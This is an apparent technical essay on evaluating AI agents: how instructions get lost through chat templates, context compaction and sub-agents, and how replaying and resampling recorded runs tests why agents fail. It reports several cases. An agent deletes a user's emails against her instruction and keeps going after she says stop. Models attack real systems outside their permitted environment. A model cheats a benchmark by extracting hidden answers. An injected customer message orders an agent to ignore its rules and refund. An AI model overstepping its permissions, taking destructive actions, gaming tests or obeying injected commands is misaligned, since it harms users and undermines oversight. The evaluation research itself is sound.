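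The developer shows only one answer per model, and a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. But a model has no clock, so the second date very probably came from added text. GPT-5.2 may have received the same text and followed the developer anyway. Another user in the discussion lists other text that OpenAI apparently adds, including defaults for tone and length.

An inserted date could easily spoil the shop's tests. Suppose a test order always has a delivery date of June 1 and the simulated customer asks for a refund nine days later. If the shop runs the test in August and the provider inserts the real date, the agent will refuse the refund because it will conclude that the 30-day return period has passed. The shop's score would fall even though the shop hadn't changed the agent or the test.

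### Two chat templates

The chat template turns the message list into the sequence of tokens the model reads. It adds special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, along with a word naming the message's role. Models differ in the roles they recognise. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* includes a system role, but Gemma 3 and earlier versions support only the user and model roles, according to Google's documentation.

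The table shows what happens to a list of two messages, a system message with the refund rule and a user message with the customer's request. Each column, read downwards, gives the text the model receives.

| Part | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-turn token and the word "system" | Start-of-turn token and the word "user" |
| 2 | Verify identity before any refund. | Verify identity before any refund. |
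| 3 | End-of-turn token | Blank line |
| 4 | Start-of-turn token and the word "user" | (nothing) |
| 5 | My headphones arrived broken. Please refund them. | My headphones arrived broken. Please refund them. |
| 6 | End-of-turn token | End-of-turn token |
| 7 | Start-of-turn token and the word "model" | Start-of-turn token and the word "model" |

The Gemma 3 column follows an example in Google's guide to chatting with the models, *與 Gemma 對話*, where the instruction is to reply like a pirate. The shop's rule reaches the model without its own role label, and only a blank line separates it from the customer's message. A customer who wrote "you can skip the identity check" would therefore be writing in the same turn and under the same role as the rule.

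A template for a model without a system role could also omit the system message or reject the request, and only a rejection would alert the shop. With a hosted model, the provider applies the template, and the shop normally sees neither the template nor the tokens.

Templates are small programs and can have bugs. lucianommartins's correction to Gemma 4's published template, *fix*, changed how the template writes empty values and made it report a clear error for one kind of malformed tool call. The correction's title also mentions preserving the model's reasoning and balancing the tokens that open and close turns. A fault in any of these could change what an agent reads after a tool call, even if an ordinary question and answer looked normal.

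### Instructions lost in compaction

Everything described so far can affect the first call of a session. Later, if the conversation grows too long, the harness may truncate it by cutting the oldest text, which is often where the instructions are. If the harness instead compacts the conversation by summarizing older text, a rule in that text stays in the model's input only if the summary repeats it or the harness keeps a copy elsewhere.

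In the best-known case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that the request had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

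Yue's own diagnosis fits OpenClaw's *Compaction*, which explains that the software summarises older turns and keeps recent ones intact. But the accounts do not include the summary that would confirm it. She had also removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. The loss of an old instruction does not explain why the agent continued after she repeatedly told it to stop.

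A controlled experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and a nearly identical instruction. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation, and a scripted user asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

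The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%). The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they were probably not fully independent. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and inbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Much of the harm came from the missing instruction, but repeating it did not fully restore the earlier behaviour. In one example, the summary also described the task as making deletions rather than suggesting them.

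*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that the effect of compaction on rule violations depends heavily on where the rule is placed. The study tested three models on five company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a saved memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result.

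In a separate test with GLM-5.1, the agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. But Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. As the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%.

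### How often rules disappear

Estimates of how often compaction loses a rule vary widely. In their main tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that only 17% survived on average. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none. They also built each long conversation by joining an average of 128 separate ones, so a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as out of date. But in a set of real coding tasks that already contained rules, no method kept more than 29% of them.

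Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller losses in real use. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 coding sessions with Claude Code. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The refund rule is an instruction about how to work, so its chance of being kept is probably below 81%.

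The risk of losing a rule grows with repeated compaction. If each compaction independently had an 81% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would survive five in a row only 35% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because a rule that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

Salle and colleagues measured this accumulation on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or base its program on the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the harness had asked the model to preserve the user's constraints. Some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of models, because GPT models compacted more often and lost more rules. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted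 an average of 2.7 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

These losses barely showed in benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues varied the length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The goal stayed the same throughout each task, and the agents could read their own files to see what they had done, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not trigger it.

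A harness can protect a rule by loading it again. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder from disk and puts it back in the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code summarises rules from subfolders along with the rest of the conversation, and they return in full only when the agent next opens a matching file. An instruction given only in conversation has no copy on disk to reload.

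### Handing work to a sub-agent

An agent can delegate part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only its result. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent receives its own system prompt and a task description from the main model, but not the earlier conversation. If a customer told the main agent to refund only one of two orders, the sub-agent would have that instruction only if the task description included it.

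According to Anthropic's documentation, most sub-agents also load the project's CLAUDE.md files, but the built-in Explore and Plan agents start without them. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the rules when it reads the result. This works for research, but if a sub-agent without the refund rule could issue refunds, the main agent could apply the rule only after a refund had been issued. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule a sub-agent must have.

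The shop therefore has no perfect place for its rule. The main agent's system prompt is safe from compaction, but ordinary sub-agents don't inherit it. The main CLAUDE.md survives compaction and reaches most, but not all, sub-agents. A fork, a special kind of sub-agent, inherits the main agent's system prompt and current conversation, so it also lacks any rule that compaction has already removed from that conversation.

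The shop could instead write the rule into the definition file of a sub-agent that handles refunds. But if the file has no description, or its header has a formatting error, Claude Code skips it without showing a message in the session. The main agent might then give the refund to a general sub-agent that never received the rule.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early 2026, many users complained that Claude Code's work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes did not affect the API, which developers use to access the models directly, so testing the same models there would not have found the problem.

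In one of the changes, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Many users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The most serious fault began on March 26 and affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit or tool call. After an hour without activity, the provider no longer holds a reusable copy of the conversation, so resuming the session is expensive. Anthropic meant to reduce this cost by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, a bug made Claude Code clear it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only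 the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, even the reasoning behind its current work disappeared. The model became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also prevented the provider from reusing earlier text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

The bug removed the model's reasoning and left the system prompt in place. In a refund run, the model would still have had the rule at step 9, but it might have lost its reasons for waiting for the customer's code. Removing reasoning is sometimes correct. Google tells developers to remove Gemma 4's reasoning between ordinary turns but to keep it between tool calls within a turn.

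At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems users had reported. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message handling made it even harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

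Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, are common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one user, but his habits show how a test suite with only fresh sessions can miss much of a person's real use.

The remaining change was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic added it on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write long replies. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader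 set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic does not say which evaluation this was or how much its results vary by chance. In a broad set of evaluations, at least one is fairly likely to show a small drop even if a line has no effect. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, and removing a line that may do harm takes little effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic removed the line. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the removed line, so both accounts may be correct.

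The length limit was present from the first call of every session, so Anthropic could detect its effect by running enough ordinary tests. More of these tests would not have revealed the reasoning bug, because none would have resumed an idle session.

### Why a fresh prompt cannot reach some faults

A test with one fresh prompt covers only the first model call of a session. At that point, the harness has not compacted the context, the user has not returned after an hour away, and the main agent has not handed work to a sub-agent. If a fault occurs only after one of these events, this kind of test will miss it, no matter how many prompts are run.

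Prompts that imitate a later stage, such as one where the customer can't supply the code, don't solve this problem, because the evaluator puts the rule into each prompt by hand. In a real run, the harness builds the context and may leave the rule out.

Full runs can also miss these faults if they are too short. Yue's agent had worked on her small inbox for weeks, and an evaluator watching it there would have had no reason to expect trouble, because the event that caused the loss depended on the amount of email.

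An evaluator can trigger some faults sooner, for example by making the harness compact at a lower limit or shortening the idle period. This saves money but can make the test too easy. In one set of agent conversations that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, about 90% of rules survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, and fewer survived in longer conversations. A shop that forces early compaction might therefore see its refund rule survive every test, then lose it in a long conversation with a real customer. After its own incident, LiteLLM began building a scripted Claude Code session that grows to about 250,000 tokens.

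## Replaying a recorded run

When a full run goes wrong, its trajectory shows what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened if one tool result had contained an extra line. An evaluator can investigate that by replaying the run, which means restoring it up to a chosen step and then inspecting it or letting the model continue.

### Four ways to use a record

The table lists four procedures that use a recorded run. They answer different questions, and most of them need more than an ordinary log.

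| Procedure | What the evaluator must have saved | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Messages, reasoning where available, tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Re-sending one recorded request | The complete request, with system prompt, tool definitions and settings; the exact model version; the original reply | Does the same input still lead to the same output? |
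| Resampling from a step | All of that, plus the environment's state at that step, or enough detail to simulate its tools | How often does the model act this way from here, and what would change it? |
| Rerunning the whole task | The task, the starting environment, the model and harness versions, the simulated user and the stopping rule | How often does the agent get into this situation and then fail? |

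Reading transcripts is the only method practical enough to use on every run. After finding the last of its four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Counting what appears in logs can mislead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a safety benchmark that hides attacks in the material an agent reads. Among 9,199 runs in which an attack succeeded, 84.9% of the attacks had arrived in data from online services. But the benchmark had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified. The 84.9% therefore reflects how the benchmark was built and is no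 evidence that agents are more easily fooled by one source than another.

A recorded request can be re-sent only if the log contains all of it, and some logs don't, including the Claude Code session files that Zechner examined. Even when the request is complete, a hosted model may give a different reply. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent recorded requests to a model run by an outside company, using the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and none of the four replies matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. The outside result rests on only four comparisons, and the service may have ignored the seed.

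A hosted model can respond differently to the same request even with the randomness set to zero. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that the model's arithmetic can vary with the number of requests the server processes together, because adding numbers in a different order changes how they round. An evaluator who uses a hosted model should therefore send the same request many times and compare how often each action occurs, rather than look for identical text.

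A rerun of the whole task quickly diverges from the record. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran conversations on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls departed from the recorded path. A rerun can therefore show how often an agent fails, but seldom why a particular run failed.

### Restoring the environment

To resume a run with working tools, the evaluator must restore the environment as well as the conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a restored environment can look perfect and still be wrong. They used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tools can fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the environment. They saved the state at 24 points, restored it, and compared what followed with the original run.

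When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original, and when 20% failed, 20 differed. The restored files matched the saved ones exactly, but they didn't include the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original.

Comparing five copies restored from the same save would have missed the fault, because they all started from the same wrong position and always matched. Checking the final grade would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the grade never changed. Only a comparison with the original run revealed the fault. In another environment, AppWorld, the program kept using databases held in memory instead of the restored files, and reported no error, until the researchers cleared the memory.

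A replay doesn't always have to match the recorded run exactly. If the shop wants to know how often its agent pays an unverified customer, random tool failures can hit different calls in each continuation, as long as they are as frequent as before. But if it wants to know whether a particular error message caused a particular refund, that message has to appear in the same place.

Anthropic and AISI could not restore the real tools when replaying the security incidents, because the model would have attacked real systems again. Instead, they had another model simulate the tool results.

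### Resampling from a chosen step

Resampling is the main way to test an explanation of what a model did. The procedure has six steps, shown here for the refund agent.

1. Choose the step. The shop picks step 9, where the agent first called the refund tool.
2. Restore the context the model had just before that step, along with the environment or a simulation of it.
3. Make a copy and edit one item in it. The shop adds the line "identity: not verified" to the order record the agent had looked up.
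4. Draw many continuations from both versions, with the same settings and the same limit on length.
5. Classify each continuation by a rule written beforehand, such as "a refund went through before a successful identity check".
6. Compare the rates for the edited and unedited versions.

Suppose the agent pays too early in 80 of 100 unedited continuations and 30 of 100 edited ones. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are those two rates and $n$ is the number of draws from each version, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

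$$(p_1-p_0)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

The extra line lowers the rate by 50 percentage points, give or take 12. The unedited draws are essential because the recorded run is only one draw and may have been unusual. They also help with grading mistakes, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. For this reason, Anthropic, which used models to classify most of its results, has more confidence in differences between conditions than in the rates themselves.

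Replacing a tool result is one of five operations Shah lists. The others are sampling the step again with nothing changed, forcing a different action, editing the earlier history, and switching to another model from that step on. Any edit has to match the environment's state. If the shop changed the conversation to show a completed identity check but left the check pending in the database, the agent might look up the check and find a contradiction that no real run would contain.

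### Many draws from one step

Sampling a thousand continuations from step 9 would give a precise rate for step 9 but almost no information about the rest of the run. For example, when Anthropic resampled a Mythos 5 run from action 58, the model acted outside its permitted environment in very roughly 80% of continuations. From action 67, only nine actions later, it did so in about 45%.

The standard correction for clustered samples gives a sense of how little the extra draws add. If an evaluator takes $k$ draws from each of $m$ steps, and two draws from the same step have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth about

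$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent draws for estimating an average over steps. With ten steps, five draws each and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 draws are worth about 23. Taking 100 draws from each step raises the total to 1,000 but its worth only to 33. Ten more steps with five draws each would do better, at 45, for a tenth of the cost. Anthropic makes the same point about the questions it put to Mythos 5 during the recorded run, where further answers at the same actions would hardly have improved its estimates.

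Studying more steps from the same run doesn't fully solve the problem, because the steps share a history and all come from one incident.

### Editing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. If it did, better evidence that the systems were real should have made it stop. The researchers chose two points before the harm began: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing a malicious package. They edited the preceding turn or inserted a new one, adding details such as genuine or fake security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

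The edits changed how often the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real. At action 67, signs of a real system raised this from about 11% to 88% of continuations, and signs of a simulation lowered it almost to zero. But the rate of action outside the permitted environment stayed near 45% in all three conditions. At action 58, that rate stayed between about 74% and 89%.

The evidence could have had a small effect that was lost in the noise, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with these figures. Noting that a target might be real also didn't lead the model to expect harm. When Anthropic added a question about possible effects on real people or systems, 17% of answers acknowledged such effects after the realistic evidence, compared with 10% with no edit, and the error bars overlapped.

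Mythos 5 did respond to blunter evidence. After Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it. A grader that recorded only "stopped" or "continued" would have missed that search. Real network software would be unlikely to print such a line, so the model may have taken it as a message from the exercise's designers.

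This result seems to conflict with AISI's, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking even when its summary stated outright that the maintainers were outside the exercise. Several differences could explain the conflict. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, and the model had not yet committed to its plan. AISI's statements were in a long summary of an attack already under way, and the model had up to 50 turns to return to the attack.

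### Evidence about permission

Opus 4.7 already described its target as a real company, so Anthropic studied a different question by comparing one edit about realism with two about permission.

| Edit | Only read data or pages | Wrote data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
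| Notice on the target's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/48, so each condition probably had 48 continuations. Assuming these were independent, the access notice lowered the rate by 46 points, give or take 18, which is far too large a drop to attribute to chance. The domain record could have lowered the rate by up to about 21 points or raised it by up to about 17. Where the observed rate was zero, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

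Correcting Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission therefore changed its behaviour. Besides differing in strength from the access notice, the operator's note was in the user's turn and gave an order, so its result shows that the model obeyed an instruction. The notice is a better test of how the model used evidence.

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model behaved differently when it saw signs of realism. It had ended its original attack after recognising a company's name. When Anthropic resumed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model de-escalated in 5.5% of continuations, but in none when Anthropic made the name and other details look fictitious.

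Anthropic also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, a technique called prefilling. The model de-escalated in every continuation when the prefill stated that the situation was real, in none when it stated that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. The neutral prefill is the right baseline for the other two because inserting any text may have made the model more likely to stop. The results show that the model's conclusion about its surroundings strongly affected its actions, but not how it would have reached that conclusion, since the researchers supplied it.

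### Would the model have stopped later?

A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions sounds alarming, but the model would have had further chances. If each block of ten actions independently had the same chance, the probability of stopping within twenty blocks, or 200 actions, would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{20}\approx0.68$$

The model would then have stopped about two times in three, though after doing considerably more damage.

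The blocks are probably not independent. Once a model has written that its targets are part of the exercise, that text stays in its context, and the model rereads it before every later decision. In the extreme case, 5.5% of continuations would stop at once and the rest would never stop, so the chance of stopping would still be 5.5% after 200 actions.

A less extreme case also gives a much lower figure than 68%. Suppose that in nine continuations out of ten the model has settled on its view and has a 1% chance of stopping in each block, while in the tenth it is still undecided and has a 46% chance. The average chance per block is again 5.5%, but the chance of stopping within twenty blocks is only about 26%. Lasting differences between continuations always lower the chance of stopping within many blocks, because the continuations most likely to stop do so early and those that remain are less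 likely to stop.

The rate could also change as the run goes on. Anthropic measured it just after the model had seen a real company's name, and it might fall as that evidence got further back in the transcript or rise if more appeared. Anthropic is unsure whether the model would eventually have stopped. Continuing some replays for 200 actions would measure this directly, but the simulated tool results would have to stay believable for much longer.

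### What a replay inherits

Invented tool results are the most obvious weakness of these experiments, because results that contradict the record or look artificial may change the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the AISI incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

A replay that starts in the middle of an attack gives the model a context full of its earlier misconduct, and it may continue partly because of that history. The resulting rate measures how often the model continues an attack already under way, and can't be used as the rate at which it would start one. Starting the replay before the first harmful action, as Anthropic did by starting at action 58, reduces the problem. Replacing the history with a summary, as AISI did, removes the model's step-by-step reasoning but keeps its plan.

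When one model's run is replayed with another model, the new model receives the other's words as its own earlier turns, including arguments it might never have made. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or a saved memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A model that receives another's bad reasoning as its own may therefore be less likely to challenge it.

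A model might also notice that it didn't write some of the text attributed to it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* tests eight models for this by asking them, after a conversation, whether someone else had inserted any of their earlier text. An evaluator could ask the same question in a separate copy of a replay to check whether the model suspects that some of the history isn't its own.

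### One-turn replays and full simulations

Anthropic gave nine models the recorded histories of three incidents, each cut off just before a harmful step, and sampled one turn. The table compares approximate replay results for four of the models with their rates in Anthropic's full simulations, where the models produced their own histories. Higher figures are better in the replay columns.

| Model | Declined in Mythos 5's run | Declined in the research model's run | Declined in Opus 4.7's run | Took severely harmful action in full simulations |
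|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 20–41% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 47–49% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% | 33% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe in one replay and no better than the worst models in another. Averaging its three results would be meaningless, because the incidents are not a sample of the situations it will meet. Its 31% in full simulations measures something different, because in those runs Opus 5 might never reach the research model's predicament, or it might reach dangerous situations that none of the three histories contain.

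Replays and full simulations also rank models differently. Mythos 5.1 declined far more often than Opus 5 in two of the replays, but the two models took severely harmful action about equally often in full simulations. Replaying a single turn can also miss later behavior, since a model that declines at first can proceed two turns later.

Comparisons with the model that produced the history are also unfair, because Anthropic studied these runs after that model had done something harmful, so they are likely to contain situations it handles particularly badly. The original model ranked at or near the bottom in each replay, but some of the newer models' advantage may come from how the incidents were selected. An evaluator could check this by also replaying incidents caused by the newer models.

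In a full simulation, no model has to continue from another model's history. But Anthropic's tester tried to provoke misconduct, so the 31% figure is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Järviniemi and colleagues compromised in their 100 simulated exercises by starting every model from a ready-made summary and then letting it act for itself. This meant no model was put at a disadvantage by being tested at the worst moment of its own earlier run.

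### Finding the decisive step

The experiments described so far start from a step the researchers had already chosen. Failure attribution means finding the step at which a failed run went wrong. Researchers commonly define this as the earliest step at which a single correction would have made the run succeed.

The cause of a failure often lies before the last harmful action. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer's message containing a hidden command to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. A developer who examined only the refund call would miss the cause, because the agent decided to pay one step earlier.

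Most methods have a model read the log and identify the step that caused the failure. Who&When, the standard benchmark for this task, contains failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, labelled with the agent and step at fault. In *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) had several copies of a model analyse each run from different angles and vote. Their method identified the right agent about 68% of the time but the exact step only 27–28%.

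In the half of the benchmark made up of runs that people selected by hand, random guessing finds the step 4% of the time, so 28% is a large improvement. In the automatically generated half, guessing already succeeds 19% of the time, so the same figure would be a smaller improvement. Accuracy on the hand-selected runs rises to 61% if an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, but that allows a window of eleven steps. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old, and a current model would probably do better.

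Better judges may still not find causes, because the labels themselves may be wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested them on failed runs by two open-weight coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. They restarted the agent from successive steps and estimated its chance of success from each one. They then asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake.

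At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. A marked step can still be a mistake, but fixing it would not have helped much if the agent could easily have recovered from it or if the run was already lost.

The refund run shows how such a curve works. The figures below are hypothetical, and "correct" means the agent makes no refund before the identity check is complete.

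| Resume just before | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| Step 4, asking for the code | 92% |
| Step 5, looking up the order without it | 88% |
| Step 6, looking up the returns policy | 45% |
| Step 9, first call to the refund tool | 20% |
| Step 10, second call | 8% |
| Step 11, sending the confirmation | 0% |

The money moves at step 10, but the largest fall in the success rate, 43 points, comes from what the agent did at step 5. The table also shows why an evaluator can't blame a step just because resampling from it produces a correct run. Resuming before step 4 produces a correct run 92% of the time, although the agent did nothing wrong at that step, because the new continuation also redoes step 5.

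Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step at which a fresh draw still measurably changes the outcome. In the refund run, that rule could pick step 10, where 8% of continuations are still correct. With 50 draws, the evaluator would probably see at least one correct continuation. With ten, there is a 43% chance of seeing none, in which case the rule would pick an earlier step. The rule finds the last good opportunity to intervene, which is useful for placing a safeguard but may not be where the trouble began.

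Some failures also have no single decisive step. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each appears to account for 70 points. These add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9%. Shah's tool uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be redrawn. A step contributes 70 points if redrawn first and 21 if redrawn second, so each gets 45.5. On an artificial example with a known answer, the tool's estimates were 44 and 45. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples. In a real conversation, a later action copied from the recorded run may make no sense after an earlier one has changed.

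Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, which replays a run up to some step and injects one error there, giving 12,326 labelled failures. These labels are more trustworthy than a reader's opinion of what caused a failure, but a method that finds inserted errors may do worse on mistakes agents make on their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed replay-based methods and found no report of how accurately any of them restored the original runs.

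For the shop, running 50 continuations from each of the twelve steps would take 600 partial runs and cost up to about $1,100 at the leaderboard's average price. Each rate would be uncertain by up to 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the fall at step 5 but not the smaller one between steps 9 and 10.

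## Changing an instruction to measure its effect

An evaluator can edit a rule just as they can edit a tool result, then compare how the agent behaves with and without it. This helps check tests as well as products, because a test's instructions may influence its results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR noted that the prompts in a harness can also influence how often models cheat. Measuring that influence would require running the same tasks with different prompts.

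### The refund test with and without the rule

If the agent breaks the refund rule in a share $p_1$ of runs when the rule is in its prompt, and in a share $p_0$ when it isn't, the rule's effect is to lower the violation rate by

$$\Delta=p_0-p_1$$

Suppose the shop simulates 40 customers who want a refund but can't supply the code. The agent serves each customer once with the rule in its prompt and once without. It pays before completing the identity check in 3 of the 40 runs with the rule (7.5%) and 20 of the 40 without it (50%). The estimated effect and its approximate 95% interval are

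$$0.425\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{40}+\frac{0.075\times0.925}{40}}=0.425\pm0.175$$

The rule therefore lowers the violation rate by 25 to 60 percentage points among customers who can't supply the code. The effect would be smaller across all customers, because most have their phones with them and the agent has less opportunity to go wrong.

The formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the agent had broken the rule in none of the 40 runs, the formula would treat that rate as exactly zero. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would put it between 0% and 8.8%.

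The grader has to apply the refund rule to every run, including those where the agent never received it. Otherwise, a model judge given the system prompt might pass the half of the runs whose prompt omits the rule. Model judges can also disagree widely on this kind of question. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models scored the same conversations for whether an agent had put the user's wishes above its system prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 conversations a score of 5 or more, while Opus 5 never gave more than 4. For the refund rule, code that checks the order of tool calls avoids both problems.

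An agent can avoid every violation by refusing all refunds, so the shop also needs to run both versions with customers who do supply the code and count how many get their money. It should count unfinished runs too. If the rule makes conversations longer and more of them reach the limit on actions, leaving those runs out would mean comparing different groups of customers.

### Other versions of the prompt

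Deleting a rule also shortens the prompt and changes the context of the remaining text. A sound test therefore needs more than two versions of the prompt, which experimenters call arms.

| Arm | What the shop changes | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Nothing | The violation rate with the rule |
| No rule | Deletes the rule and any copies of it | The violation rate without the rule |
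| Neutral text | Replaces the rule with an unrelated sentence of the same length | Whether any text in that place would have had an effect |
| Rule moved | Puts the same words elsewhere, such as in the latest user message | Whether the rule's position matters |
| Marker added | Adds a harmless instruction next to the rule, such as ending each message with a certain word | Whether text in that place reaches the model |

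The shop has to look for copies of the instruction because the description of the refund tool may also mention the identity check. If it does, and the shop deletes only the sentence in the system prompt, the shop measures only the effect that sentence has beyond the effect of the tool description.

Chen's main experiment on compaction shows why an arm without the rule is useful. Across seven models and nine tasks, agents took the forbidden action in 30% of runs after compaction and in none when the full conversation was still in view. Agents that never received the rule took it in 47% of runs. With the full conversation in view, the rule therefore lowered the rate by 47 percentage points, and compaction removed nearly two thirds of that reduction.

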